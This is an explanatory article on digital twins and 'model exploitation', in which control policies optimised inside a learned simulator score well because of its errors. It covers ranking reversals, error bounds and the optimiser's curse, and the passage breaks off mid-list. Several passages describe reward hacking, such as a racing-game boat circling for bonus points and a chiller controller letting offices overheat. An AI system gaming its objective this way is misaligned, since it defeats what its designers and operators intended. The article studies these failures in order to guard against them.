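# Bayesian uncertainty in digital twins: how to keep control policies from exploiting a learned simulator's errors

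## Digital twins and the control policies trained inside them

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, a wind turbine or a power grid. Data from the system keep the model up to date, and operators use it to monitor the system, predict its behaviour and choose how to run it. The system being modelled is called the physical twin, or the real system.

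Engineers now often use an optimisation program to choose a control policy. The program tests policies in the twin over a very large number of simulated steps and keeps the one with the best simulated result. This works to the extent that the twin is accurate. If the twin was learned from limited data, the program tends to choose policies that score well because of the twin's errors, a failure researchers call model exploitation. Bayesian methods, which keep many plausible models instead of a single best one, offer a possible defence.

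### What counts as a digital twin

The term "digital twin" dates from around 2010, when a NASA roadmapping effort co-led by John Vickers described a simulation that would mirror the life of an individual flying vehicle. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) uses a wider definition that also covers natural and social systems. Under this definition, a digital twin is a virtual representation that can predict, informs decisions, and changes as data arrive from its physical twin. The definition centers on a two-way flow in which measurements go from the system to the model and decisions based on the model change the system.

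A stricter test is how much of that flow is automatic. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, used it to sort the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. A digital model has no automatic data flow in either direction; *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a computer-aided design drawing of a car. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends none back, like the dashboard display of the car's speed and mileage. Only a digital twin has automatic data flow in both directions, and Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications that described one.

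In everyday usage, people often call a digital shadow a twin, as Liu and David (2026) observe in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) openly calls its model a twin, although for cybersecurity reasons the model is very unlikely ever to control the computing facilities it represents. The National Academies also let the return path run through a person, so a twin that only advises an operator still qualifies. The stricter test has limited relevance to model exploitation, because a bad policy does the same damage whether software or an engineer enters it into the plant's control system. The engineer does, however, have a chance to notice that the policy looks odd.

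Even under the loose definition, Liu and David exclude monitoring software, which typically has no central model of the system, and ordinary closed-loop control. A thermostat, for example, acts on measurements but contains no model of the building for predicting what would happen under a different control rule.

### From data to policy and back

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe the whole cycle for data-centre cooling. The same cycle, with small changes, fits most uses of a twin for control.

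1. Sensors record temperatures, flow rates and power draw every few minutes, and engineers gather past records and equipment specifications.
2. Engineers build the model and fit its parameters. They look for the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between what the sensors measured and what the model predicts.
3. A learning algorithm searches for a good policy, meaning a rule that gives the control action for each observed state, by running candidate policies in the twin. Zhang and colleagues train several algorithms and store the resulting policies in a library.
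4. While the plant runs, the stored policies propose actions and the twin simulates each one from the plant's current condition. If an action would break a safety limit, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted one. An expert may review the winner.
5. The best action goes to the real plant, and the sensors record what happens.
6. New measurements correct the twin's estimate of the plant's current condition and, as components age, its parameters. The cycle then repeats.

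This cycle has two weaknesses. The fitting produces one set of parameter values and keeps no record of other sets that would have matched the data almost as well. The same model is also used to train and check the policies, so an error that made a bad policy look good in training will also make it look good in the check.

Zhang and colleagues report that their best policy used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller and kept the air entering the servers between 18 °C and 27 °C throughout. They measured the energy use and temperatures inside the twin of a real data centre, not in the data centre itself. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86% on historical data, so the predicted saving is only about twice the error. Some of that error will cancel because it affects both controllers. But the new policy ran the fans slower than the old rules did, and the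 twin's accuracy under the old rules is weaker evidence of its accuracy in conditions the plant has seldom been in.

Operators accept this risk because the alternative is to experiment on the plant, which is slow and risky. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly a fifth of high-impact data-centre outages cost more than a million dollars. Actions in a simulator have no consequences, according to the definition Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) give in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*. Unlike a real plant, a simulator also lets an algorithm run many copies in parallel, return to any earlier state, and try several actions from the same starting point. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe where control programs trained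 in a digital twin took over heating and cooling in 2020.

### States, actions and returns

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves a policy by trial and error. One example of a system to control is a chiller plant, which cools the water that air-conditions a large building. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked on two such plants for DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane.

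The state s is what the controller observes, here 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates, taken every five minutes. The action a is what it can change, here 12 quantities, including target temperatures and on/off switches for equipment. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the plant will be in state s′ five minutes later if the controller takes action a in state s. It is a probability because the same action can lead to different results on two similar afternoons. The reward r is a score for each step, here the negative of the energy used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward.

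A policy, π, gives an action for every state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the weights shrink. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours of five-minute intervals. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead window instead of discounting, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand.

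A digital twin built for control estimates the plant's transition probabilities. Starting from some state, the policy picks an action, the twin produces the next state, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence of simulated states and actions is called a rollout. The average return over many rollouts is the twin's estimate of how good the policy is. The optimiser searches for the policy with the highest estimate, without access to the return on the real plant.

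### Learning with and without a model

Model-based reinforcement learning first estimates the transition probabilities and then uses them to find a policy. Model-free reinforcement learning learns directly from experience how good each action is in each state, without predicting which state comes next. Luo and colleagues used the model-free approach. They had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they trained neural networks to predict how much energy the plant would use over the look-ahead window, given a state and an action. They retrained the networks every day on data from the running plant.

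In live tests of three months each, the new controller alternated daily with Trane's own and cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly counts this as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. The plants yielded only about 300 data points a day, and the managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks, but they could tolerate small breaches of the limits on sensor readings. Learning during live operation is much harder to defend where a breach could destroy equipment or harm a patient.

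Model-based algorithms make better use of scarce data than model-free ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that on some problems every model-free algorithm needs a number of trial runs that doubles with each step added to the planning horizon, while a model-based algorithm can solve them with far fewer. This is a worst-case result, so it is weak evidence about any particular chiller. The labels can also be misleading, because engineers often run a model-free algorithm inside a twin. The method is still model-based with respect to the real plant, since the policy depends on the twin's predictions and inherits their errors.

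Methods also differ in where their data come from. An online method collects data by interacting with the system and recording the results of its own actions. An offline method has only a fixed dataset, usually the records of the controller that ran the plant before. The quality of these records depends on their coverage, meaning how well they sample the states and actions that a new policy would visit.

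Luo and colleagues had almost a year of records from the old rule-based controller, but the coverage was poor because the rules were deterministic and many of the actions never changed. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but when the engineers varied the action in the input, the prediction often did not change. The networks had learned to predict from the state alone. Their low error on past data hid the fact that they could not compare actions usefully, which is what a controller needs them for.

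This problem can be easy to miss when training in a twin, because the learning algorithm can interact with the twin as freely as any online method, for millions of steps if needed. But if engineers built the twin from a fixed dataset, those steps add no information about the real plant beyond what is already in the dataset and the engineers' equations.

### What different twins learn from data

In a physics-based twin, engineers write down the equations and fit a few constants to data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) models the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, this way. One of its equations is an energy balance, in which the returning water is warmer than the supply water by the heat load divided by the product of the flow rate and the water's heat capacity. Another relates pump power to the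 cube of the flow rate. Jadhav and Liu used the 47,186 usable records from 2023 to fit constants such as the pump power at a reference flow.

Such a model can make sensible predictions for flows that nobody has tried, because energy balances also hold at those flows. This matters for Jadhav and Liu because much of their predicted saving comes from running the pumps slower than the operators do. They estimate a saving of 20.4% from changing flow alone and 30.1% from changing supply temperature as well. The second figure falls to 27.8% when the model accounts for equipment that can adjust only gradually. These figures are predictions from a model that runs offline on historical records. Kritzinger and colleagues would presumably class it as a digital model.

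The equations can also be wrong, and records from a narrow range of operation may not reveal the error. Under the cubic law, halving the flow cuts pump power to an eighth, but with an exponent of 2 it would fall only to a quarter. Jadhav and Liu acknowledge that real pumps may depart from the cubic law, and they recompute their results with exponents of 2 and 2.5.

A neural-network twin learns the whole relation between state, action and next state from the records. It needs no equations and runs fast, which matters because detailed airflow simulations are too slow for real-time control. But it needs a lot of data, and its predictions become unreliable outside the conditions those data cover. Without equations to constrain it, the network can also predict that a room will cool down with the chillers off.

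Hybrid twins combine the two. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that trains a network to minimise both its mismatch with the data and its violation of physical laws, with a weight that sets the balance between them. *Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the physical equations and fits only the relation they leave open. It trains the twin alongside two control policies, one from model-based optimisation and one from model-free learning, and whichever performs better controls the real system. The tests, on a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a cryogenic tank, all used synthetic data in which the true relation was known, so the "real system" was itself a simulation. The twin therefore had the right equations from the start, which it would not have for a real plant.

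### Two roles for a simulator

Only some simulators in reinforcement learning are meant to stand in for a real system. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) recalls suggesting to a collaborator that they build a simulator for a project on wireless networks. The collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be an enormous research project in itself. He had in mind what Jiang calls a digital twin, a near-exact replica that produces the policy for the real network. Jiang meant a much cruder test ground, which he calls a "vibe simulator", for checking that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the evaluation work together. Engineers then discard the policy trained there and train the final one on data from the real system.

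A digital twin is meant to escape the limits of the real system, so an algorithm may gather any amount of simulated experience. A vibe simulator has to reproduce those limits, so if the real project will have only a fixed dataset, the simulated project should too. Vandergrift and colleagues draw a related distinction between solving a simulator for its own sake and using it as a proxy for learning in the field, but they deliberately leave out the case of Jiang's digital twin, in which a policy moves from a simulator to the real world.

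Exploiting a simulator's errors is a deployment problem only for digital twins, because policies trained in them are used on the real plant. A policy trained in a vibe simulator never reaches the plant, but if it exploits a modelling error, it may make the algorithm look better than it is, which can waste months. Jiang adds that an accurate twin may not be feasible for many systems, especially those that involve complex physics or human behaviour.

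Even a good twin leaves its users uncertain about what the real system will do. Some of this is epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about how a chiller responds to an untried setting, which more data would remove. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system itself, such as how many people walk into the building tomorrow, and remains however much data the sensors collect.

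## What model exploitation is

Model exploitation occurs when optimisation in an imperfect model favours a policy because of the model's errors, and that policy does worse in reality than one that scored lower in the model. A clear example comes from a video game in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a neural network to imitate the game from recordings of random play. They then searched for a policy entirely inside the imitation, scoring each policy by how many time steps the player survived, up to a limit of 2,100.

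In the least random version of the learned simulator, the best policy survived for 2,086 steps on average. In the real game it survived for 193, no better than the 210 steps of a player moving at random. The policy had learned to move in ways that don't work in the real game. In some simulated rollouts, its movements kept the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball did start to form, the right movement made it disappear.

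The imitation overstated the policy's score by nearly 1,900 steps, and the search passed over much better policies. For example, a policy that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a noisier version of the imitation survived for 1,092 steps in the real game. One formal definition of model exploitation is based on the overstated score, and another is based on the choice of a worse policy.

### A gap in value

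Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, give the usual definition, which compares a policy's real return with its return in the model:

real return ≥ predicted return − C

C is the largest amount by which the model can overestimate a policy's return. If C is small, an optimiser can gain little by exploiting the model's errors.

An operator who knew C could be sure that a new policy would outperform the current controller in reality whenever the twin's prediction for the new policy exceeded the controller's real return by more than C. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) derive a formula for C from the model's prediction error on the states the current controller visited and how far the new policy's actions depart from the controller's. C also grows with the square of the effective horizon.

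In practice the formula often gives a value too large to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, a prediction error of 0.01 makes C equal to 198, even if the new policy acts exactly like the old one. No policy can collect more than 100, so the formula guarantees nothing. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. A related bound in the same paper, taken literally, implies that it is best never to use the model.

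The value gap also counts errors that do no harm. A twin might overstate the return of every chiller policy by 20 units because it leaves out a pump that always runs. C would then be at least 20, but the best policy in the twin would still be the best one for the building. A much smaller error can do damage if it overstates one policy's return more than another's.

### A reversal of ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by the order in which two models rank policies. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are T. Two sets of transition probabilities, T and T′, are exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, such that

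J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real plant and T′ is the twin, policy π earns a higher return than π′ in the plant but a lower return in the twin. A twin that overstates every return by 20 units does not cause this reversal, because it leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

The paper's main theorem is that such a pair almost always exists. It has three conditions:

- The set of policies must contain an open subset. This means that it includes some policy together with every policy reachable from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities.
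- Neither model may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return.
- The two models must not be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

Under these conditions, the two models rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

The proof can be pictured using a map on which each point is a policy and the height of the ground is that policy's return. The real plant and the twin give two landscapes over the same map. The gradient at each point is the direction of steepest climb. If the two gradients at some point differ in direction, there is a small step from that point that goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. The policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair.

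A reversal can therefore be avoided only if the two gradients point the same way wherever both exist and are nonzero. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the gradients agree in this way on any open region of policies, the agreement extends to all policies. This holds because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values on a small region determine its values everywhere else. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which the third condition rules out.

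A twin learned from limited data will almost never rank every possible policy as the plant does, so the theorem applies to nearly all such twins in principle. But the reversal it guarantees may be tiny, because the step in the proof can be arbitrarily small. The theorem also gives no reason to expect an optimiser to choose the policy that the twin ranks higher but that performs worse on the plant. Bhamidipaty and colleagues modelled their definition on the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Skalse and colleagues deliberately ignore the optimiser's path, arguing that optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is too poorly understood to predict which policies it will reach. They acknowledge that this makes their definition conservative.

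Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the reversals occur even among policies whose return is close to the best possible, not only among bad policies that no sensible algorithm would produce. Reversals among near-optimal policies do limited harm, because if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best real return, choosing the wrong one lowers the real return by at most 0.1. The theorem does not establish the harmful kind of reversal, in which the twin's top policy is far from the best.

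The theorem also does not cover some common ways of using a twin. It assumes finitely many states and actions, but a chiller's temperature readings vary continuously. A finite library of stored policies, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for data-centre cooling, contains no open subset. A twin will rank such a library correctly if its error on each policy is less than half the smallest difference between any two policies' real returns. The theorem may also not apply to a controller with only a few adjustable settings, because those settings can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of all possible policies.

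### How errors compound

To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

Whether such a pair can exist depends on how wrong the twin is at each step and on how many steps matter. The paper measures the error at each step by δ, the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions over all states and actions. For a given state and action, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next state. If δ is 0.01, the two models' probabilities for any event at the next step differ by at most one percentage point.

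The link between one-step errors and errors in the return is a result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved it by tracking how much the two models' predictions overlap. Suppose the same policy runs in both models from the same starting state, so that the overlap is complete at first. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. In the worst case, the part that no longer overlaps earns a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives the largest possible error in a policy's return:

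B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Here h is the effective horizon, and the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both models. The original lemma in effect adds a fresh error of δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, it would have misplaced 200% of the probability after 200 steps. The results of the two formulas drift apart as the horizon grows, as the figures for δ = 0.01 show:

| Effective horizon (steps) | Highest possible return | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
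|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

An error of one percentage point per step is almost harmless over 11 steps, but over 100 steps it can account for half of the highest possible return.

The tolerance and the error bound together give a safe horizon. Suppose a pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both models. The errors in their two returns must then add up to more than 2ε. Neither error can exceed B, so B must be greater than ε. It follows that no such pair exists when B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest effective horizon for which this holds:

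H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

For example, if δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. For a chiller controller that acts every five minutes, that is 55 minutes. The tolerance of 1 equals the most a policy can earn in a single step, or about 9% of the highest possible return over 11 steps.

A longer horizon requires a much more accurate twin. To plan over 100 steps with the same tolerance of 1, δ would have to fall to about 0.0001. If the operator instead keeps the tolerance at 9% of the highest possible return, δ can be about 0.001. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a simpler rule of keeping the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which in the example gives 10 steps instead of 11.

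The term "safe horizon" could mislead an operator, because a violation requires the gap to exceed ε in both models. A policy that looks better in the twin by less than ε but is worse in reality by more than ε would not count. Lobel and Parr show that the real loss from using the twin's best policy is at most 2B, so the loss in the worked example could be as much as 2 units, twice the tolerance.

Operators also cannot calculate δ directly, since it depends on the real plant's unknown transition probabilities. Because δ is a maximum, a single badly modelled state can make it large, even if no policy ever reaches that state. Small numerical errors can also make it large. If a twin predicts exactly 18.01 °C and the plant always settles at exactly 18.00 °C, the two distributions do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. The formula shows how errors compound, but few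 operators could use it to set a planning horizon.

### An accurate twin that fails and an inaccurate one that works

In a simple example, a plant can run in mode A or mode B, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs and nothing after a breakdown, which is permanent. In reality, mode A is harmless and mode B carries a 1% risk of breakdown at each step. The twin swaps these risks. It still looks accurate, because its one-step probabilities are off by at most one percentage point and it correctly predicts that the plant will most likely keep running in either mode.

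With an effective horizon of 100 steps, always using mode A has a real return of 100, and always using mode B has a real return of about 50. The optimiser picks mode B, for which the twin predicts 100, and loses about half the available return. This is exploitation under both definitions. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the two returns are 11 and 10, so the reversal is 1, exactly the tolerance in the worked example. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this construction to prove that no formula based on ε and δ alone can guarantee a longer safe horizon.

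An inaccurate twin can still lead to the right choice. In another of the paper's examples, a system has three states, only one of which earns a reward, and the policy has a single setting, the probability of choosing the better of two actions. The twin mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance, which makes δ equal to 0.14. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, this allows an error of up to 5.58 in a return that cannot exceed 10. But raising the setting increases the return in both the twin and the real system, so the optimiser correctly chooses the maximum. This twin is therefore rightly acceptable under the ranking definition, even though the value gap could make it look dangerous.

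This success depends on the policies being so restricted. The 30% of pure chance amounts to restarting the system at random, because the system also starts in a random state. Policies therefore rank in the same order in the twin as they would in the real system with an effective horizon of 2.7 steps instead of 10. If the policy could choose differently in each state, the top-ranked policy in the twin might be one that earns quick rewards but reduces later ones.

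Bhamidipaty and colleagues also searched by computer for exploitable models of the same three-state system. One model they found has a δ of 0.81, but its largest reversal is only 0.66. Another has a smaller δ, 0.64, and a reversal of 4.35. The size of a model's errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do, which depends on which policies the errors make look better than they are.

The game has a similar case. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their best policy in a version of the imitation with extra randomness, where fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game. The network also failed to keep track of the number of monsters. Yet the policy survived longer in the real game (1,092 steps) than in the imitation (918 steps). This is encouraging, but Ha and Schmidhuber report only one policy for each level of noise, so it does not show that the noisy imitation ranked policies correctly.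 Adding even more noise produced a policy that survived only 753 steps in the real game.

### Related problems

Every twin makes prediction errors, but most of them don't affect the choice of policy. Exploitation involves errors that are "to the policy's advantage" (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018, *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*). The boundary between exploitation and ordinary error is not always clear. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) includes among its examples a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. This omission presumably made driving on look better than stopping, but the car's planner probably ran into it by accident, without a long search that could have singled it out.

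Distribution shift occurs when the model has to make predictions in conditions that differ from its training data. It often accompanies exploitation, and *RENEW* describes exploitation as concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high. But each can occur without the other. A physics-based twin with the right equations can stay accurate at untried flow rates. Conversely, if two familiar operating modes carry slightly different risks, chance can make the riskier one look safer in the records.

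Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the drop in performance when a controller moves from a simulator to a physical robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues treat this as the same failure as model exploitation, but a drop alone is weaker evidence of exploitation than a reversed ranking of controllers. If the simulator leaves out some friction and every gait is 10% slower on the real robot, the fastest gait in the simulator is still the fastest on the robot.

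Model exploitation most resembles reward hacking, in which the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the course. A chiller controller that saves energy by letting the offices overheat is hacking its reward if the reward counts only energy. If it runs the fans too slowly because the twin wrongly predicts that the rooms will stay cool, it is exploiting the model. In many cases, a test on the real plant can distinguish the two, because the score stays high under reward hacking but is lower than predicted under model exploitation.

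*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which are usually fixed by changing the reward, from flawed learning environments, which are usually fixed by repairing the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy give the example of a simulated maze in which a policy can pass through walls. People who judge the simulated routes by how well they solve the maze may prefer one that goes through a wall, and using their judgements as a reward would then reinforce the exploitation. They will reject that route if they are judging realism instead.

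*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. Suppose policy π is better in reality but policy π′ is better in the twin. The proof keeps the real transition probabilities and defines a second reward function. Its value for each state-action pair is the discounted number of times π′ visits that pair in reality, minus the discounted number for π. π′ beats π under this second reward, but π still beats π′ under the true one, which fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The second reward reproduces the twin's ranking of these two policies, but it may rank other policies differently from the twin.

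Not every case of reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation. Suppose the true reward is 1 whenever the controller presses button A, and a faulty reward is 1 whenever it presses button B. Always pressing A is best under the true reward and worst under the faulty one. Neither reward depends on the system's state, so no error in a twin's prediction of the next state could cause this reversal.

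Faulty rewards and faulty transition models also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set, some faulty reward changes the ranking without reversing any pair, for instance by turning a difference into a tie. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition to this result and show that it has no equivalent for transition models. Their counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward in every state, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every possible twin ranks these three correctly, so the missing guarantee is harmless in this case.

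### Where the term comes from

The problem was known before it was called model exploitation. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, noted that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume that it is correct. "Exploiting" in that title has almost the opposite sense to the modern term, because Schneider wanted to use the model's uncertainty estimates to prevent catastrophic failures during learning. "Model bias" was the usual name for the problem in a group of works that includes Deisenroth and Rasmussen's 2011 paper on PILCO, a Bayesian method for learning controllers from little data.

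In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues wrote that policies "exploit" regions where the model has too little data. Ha and Schmidhuber described their fireball-dodging policy under the heading "Cheating the World Model". In 2019, Janner and colleagues used the phrase "model exploitation", which is now the standard term.

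## Why optimisation finds a twin's errors

Ranking errors do harm because the optimiser chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high either because the policy is good or because the twin overrates it. The chosen policy is therefore more likely than the others to be overrated, even when the twin's errors are purely random. The problem gets worse when the plant's records leave out the actions a new policy would use, and when engineers train the twin to predict the next step rather than to compare policies.

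### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average. This happens even if each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

Suppose ten policies all have a true return of 0, and the twin's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten predicted returns will average 1.54, so an operator who picks that policy and trusts the prediction will overestimate its return by 1.54 on average. With 100 policies the average overestimate is 2.51, and with a million it is 4.86.

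*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. Let A be the policy with the highest predicted return and B the policy with the highest true return. A's predicted return is at least as high as B's, and A's true return is no higher than B's. The twin therefore overestimates A's return by at least as much as it overestimates B's. Because B does not depend on the twin's predictions, the error on B averages 0, so the error on A averages 0 or more.

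Running more rollouts doesn't remove this error, because the twin's errors are fixed after training. Extra rollouts only measure the same wrong prediction more precisely. The randomness comes from the training data, since a different year of records would have produced a twin with different errors.

When all the policies are equally good, the operator is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. The curse does harm when a better policy is available. Suppose the operator knows from experience that the current controller earns 1, while every new candidate truly earns 0 and has the same random error as before. If the optimiser tests one candidate, there is a 16% chance that the twin's estimate for it will exceed 1 and the operator will switch to it. The chance of switching rises to 82% with 10 candidates and almost 100% with 100, so in this example a stronger search makes a worse real result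 more likely.

A wider search usually also finds some policies that really are better. Whether it helps overall depends on how much the true returns differ relative to the twin's errors. Smith and Winkler worked this out for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. The figures below come from their 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
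|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper's figure of 0.22 for the overestimate at a gap of 1 is too low, so the curse fades more slowly as the gap grows than the paper suggests.

These calculations assume independent errors, but policies tested in the same twin share many errors. Two policies that differ only slightly will have nearly the same error. Smith and Winkler show that such positive correlation reduces the overestimate. A million policies in one twin therefore behave like far fewer independent ones, and the figure of 4.86 is too high for them.

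The errors also differ in size, which has the opposite effect. Suppose 90 policies resemble the current controller and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. All 100 would actually earn 0. The twin's top-ranked policy will be one of the 10 unfamiliar ones about nine times in ten. The optimiser therefore tends to pick the policies for which the twin's estimates are least accurate, even though the twin does not overrate them on average. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value.

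### Actions missing from the records

A plant's operating records cover only the actions its existing controller took, and that controller may have left many others untried, as in the chiller plants Luo and colleagues studied. More records from the same controller do not help much, because they make a twin more accurate at familiar settings without testing it at others.

A small system adapted from an example in *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) shows how an optimiser responds to such a gap. The system has one state, x, which the operator wants to keep as high as possible. At each step, an action a changes x by a − a³ plus random noise. Small positive actions raise x and large ones lower it. The best constant action is about 0.58, which raises x by 0.385 per step.

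Suppose the existing controller has only used actions between −0.5 and 0.5, spread evenly over that range. The engineers fit a simple twin in which the change in x is proportional to the action. With plenty of data, the best fit is

predicted change = 0.85a

Across the recorded range, this prediction is within 0.05 of the true average change, so the twin would look accurate on historical data.

The engineers then let the optimiser use actions up to 1.5. A straight line has no peak, so the optimiser picks 1.5. The twin predicts that this will raise x by 1.275 per step, but in the real system x falls by 1.875 per step. Holding the action at 0.5, the edge of the recorded range, would have raised x by 0.375 per step.

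This failure did not require unlucky data. The twin's predictions for untried actions depended on an assumption, which happened to be favourable. If it had been unfavourable, the optimiser would have stayed within the recorded range and done no damage. A twin may overestimate the results of some untried actions and underestimate those of others, but only the overestimates make the optimiser more likely to choose the actions concerned.

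Pessimistic errors also do harm, because they hide good policies. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) gives an example from Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has to run. Spieler and Behnke took a network that had learned to predict returns while a weak policy controlled the dog, and used it to evaluate a much stronger policy. Its predictions were far too low and roughly the same for every episode. They suggest that the network had not been trained on the states and actions that lead to high returns.

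An online method can correct an optimistic error by trying the action on the real plant. In the small system, one step at 1.5 would show x falling, and the engineers could add that result to the records. With a fixed dataset, no new data can reveal the error until the policy runs on the real plant. A policy may also leave the recorded conditions without taking any unusual action, because small one-step errors compound and make the simulated state drift.

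### Trained to predict, used to rank

Records that cover a wider range of actions do not always lead to a better choice of policy. In Amad and van der Schaar's original version of the example, the records cover actions evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and the twin is still a straight line. The best-fitting slope is now −0.35, because the largest actions have the largest effects and dominate the squared error. The twin therefore predicts that positive actions lower x, and it ranks three policies that each use a constant action (−0.58, 0 or 0.58) in the reverse of their true order. A line with a positive slope would fit the data worse but rank all three correctly.

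Engineers usually train a twin to minimise its one-step prediction error over every variable and every recorded step, but the choice between policies may depend on only a few of those variables and steps. Amad and van der Schaar give the example of a twin for patients with septic shock, whose doctors rely on a few indicators such as blood pressure and lactate levels. A twin with limited capacity may use much of it to predict measurements that matter little for the treatment.

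Some digital twins are too limited to match the real system on the recorded states and actions, however well engineers set their parameters. A theorem shows that even the best-fitting twin of this kind ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward function.

The proof constructs the two policies from one of the twin's errors. Suppose that after a certain action a pump restarts with probability 0.30, but the twin estimates 0.20. One policy takes the action and earns 1 if the pump restarts. The other takes a different action that earns 0.25 for certain. The first policy is better in reality because it earns 0.30 on average, but the twin ranks the second one higher. Another theorem covers the case where the same family of models includes one with a better estimate, such as 0.28. That model ranks the two policies correctly, although it fits the data as a whole less well.

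The first theorem is weak evidence against one-step training, because the same proof works for any twin with an error, whatever its training objective. The proof also relies on a reward function chosen to suit the error, whereas an operator has a particular reward in mind. The theorem by Bhamidipaty and colleagues takes the reward as given but requires a much larger set of policies.

Amad and van der Schaar's experiments are better evidence. They test a training method, also called DT² (for "decision-targeted digital twin"), which adds policy ranking to the training objective. It works in three steps:

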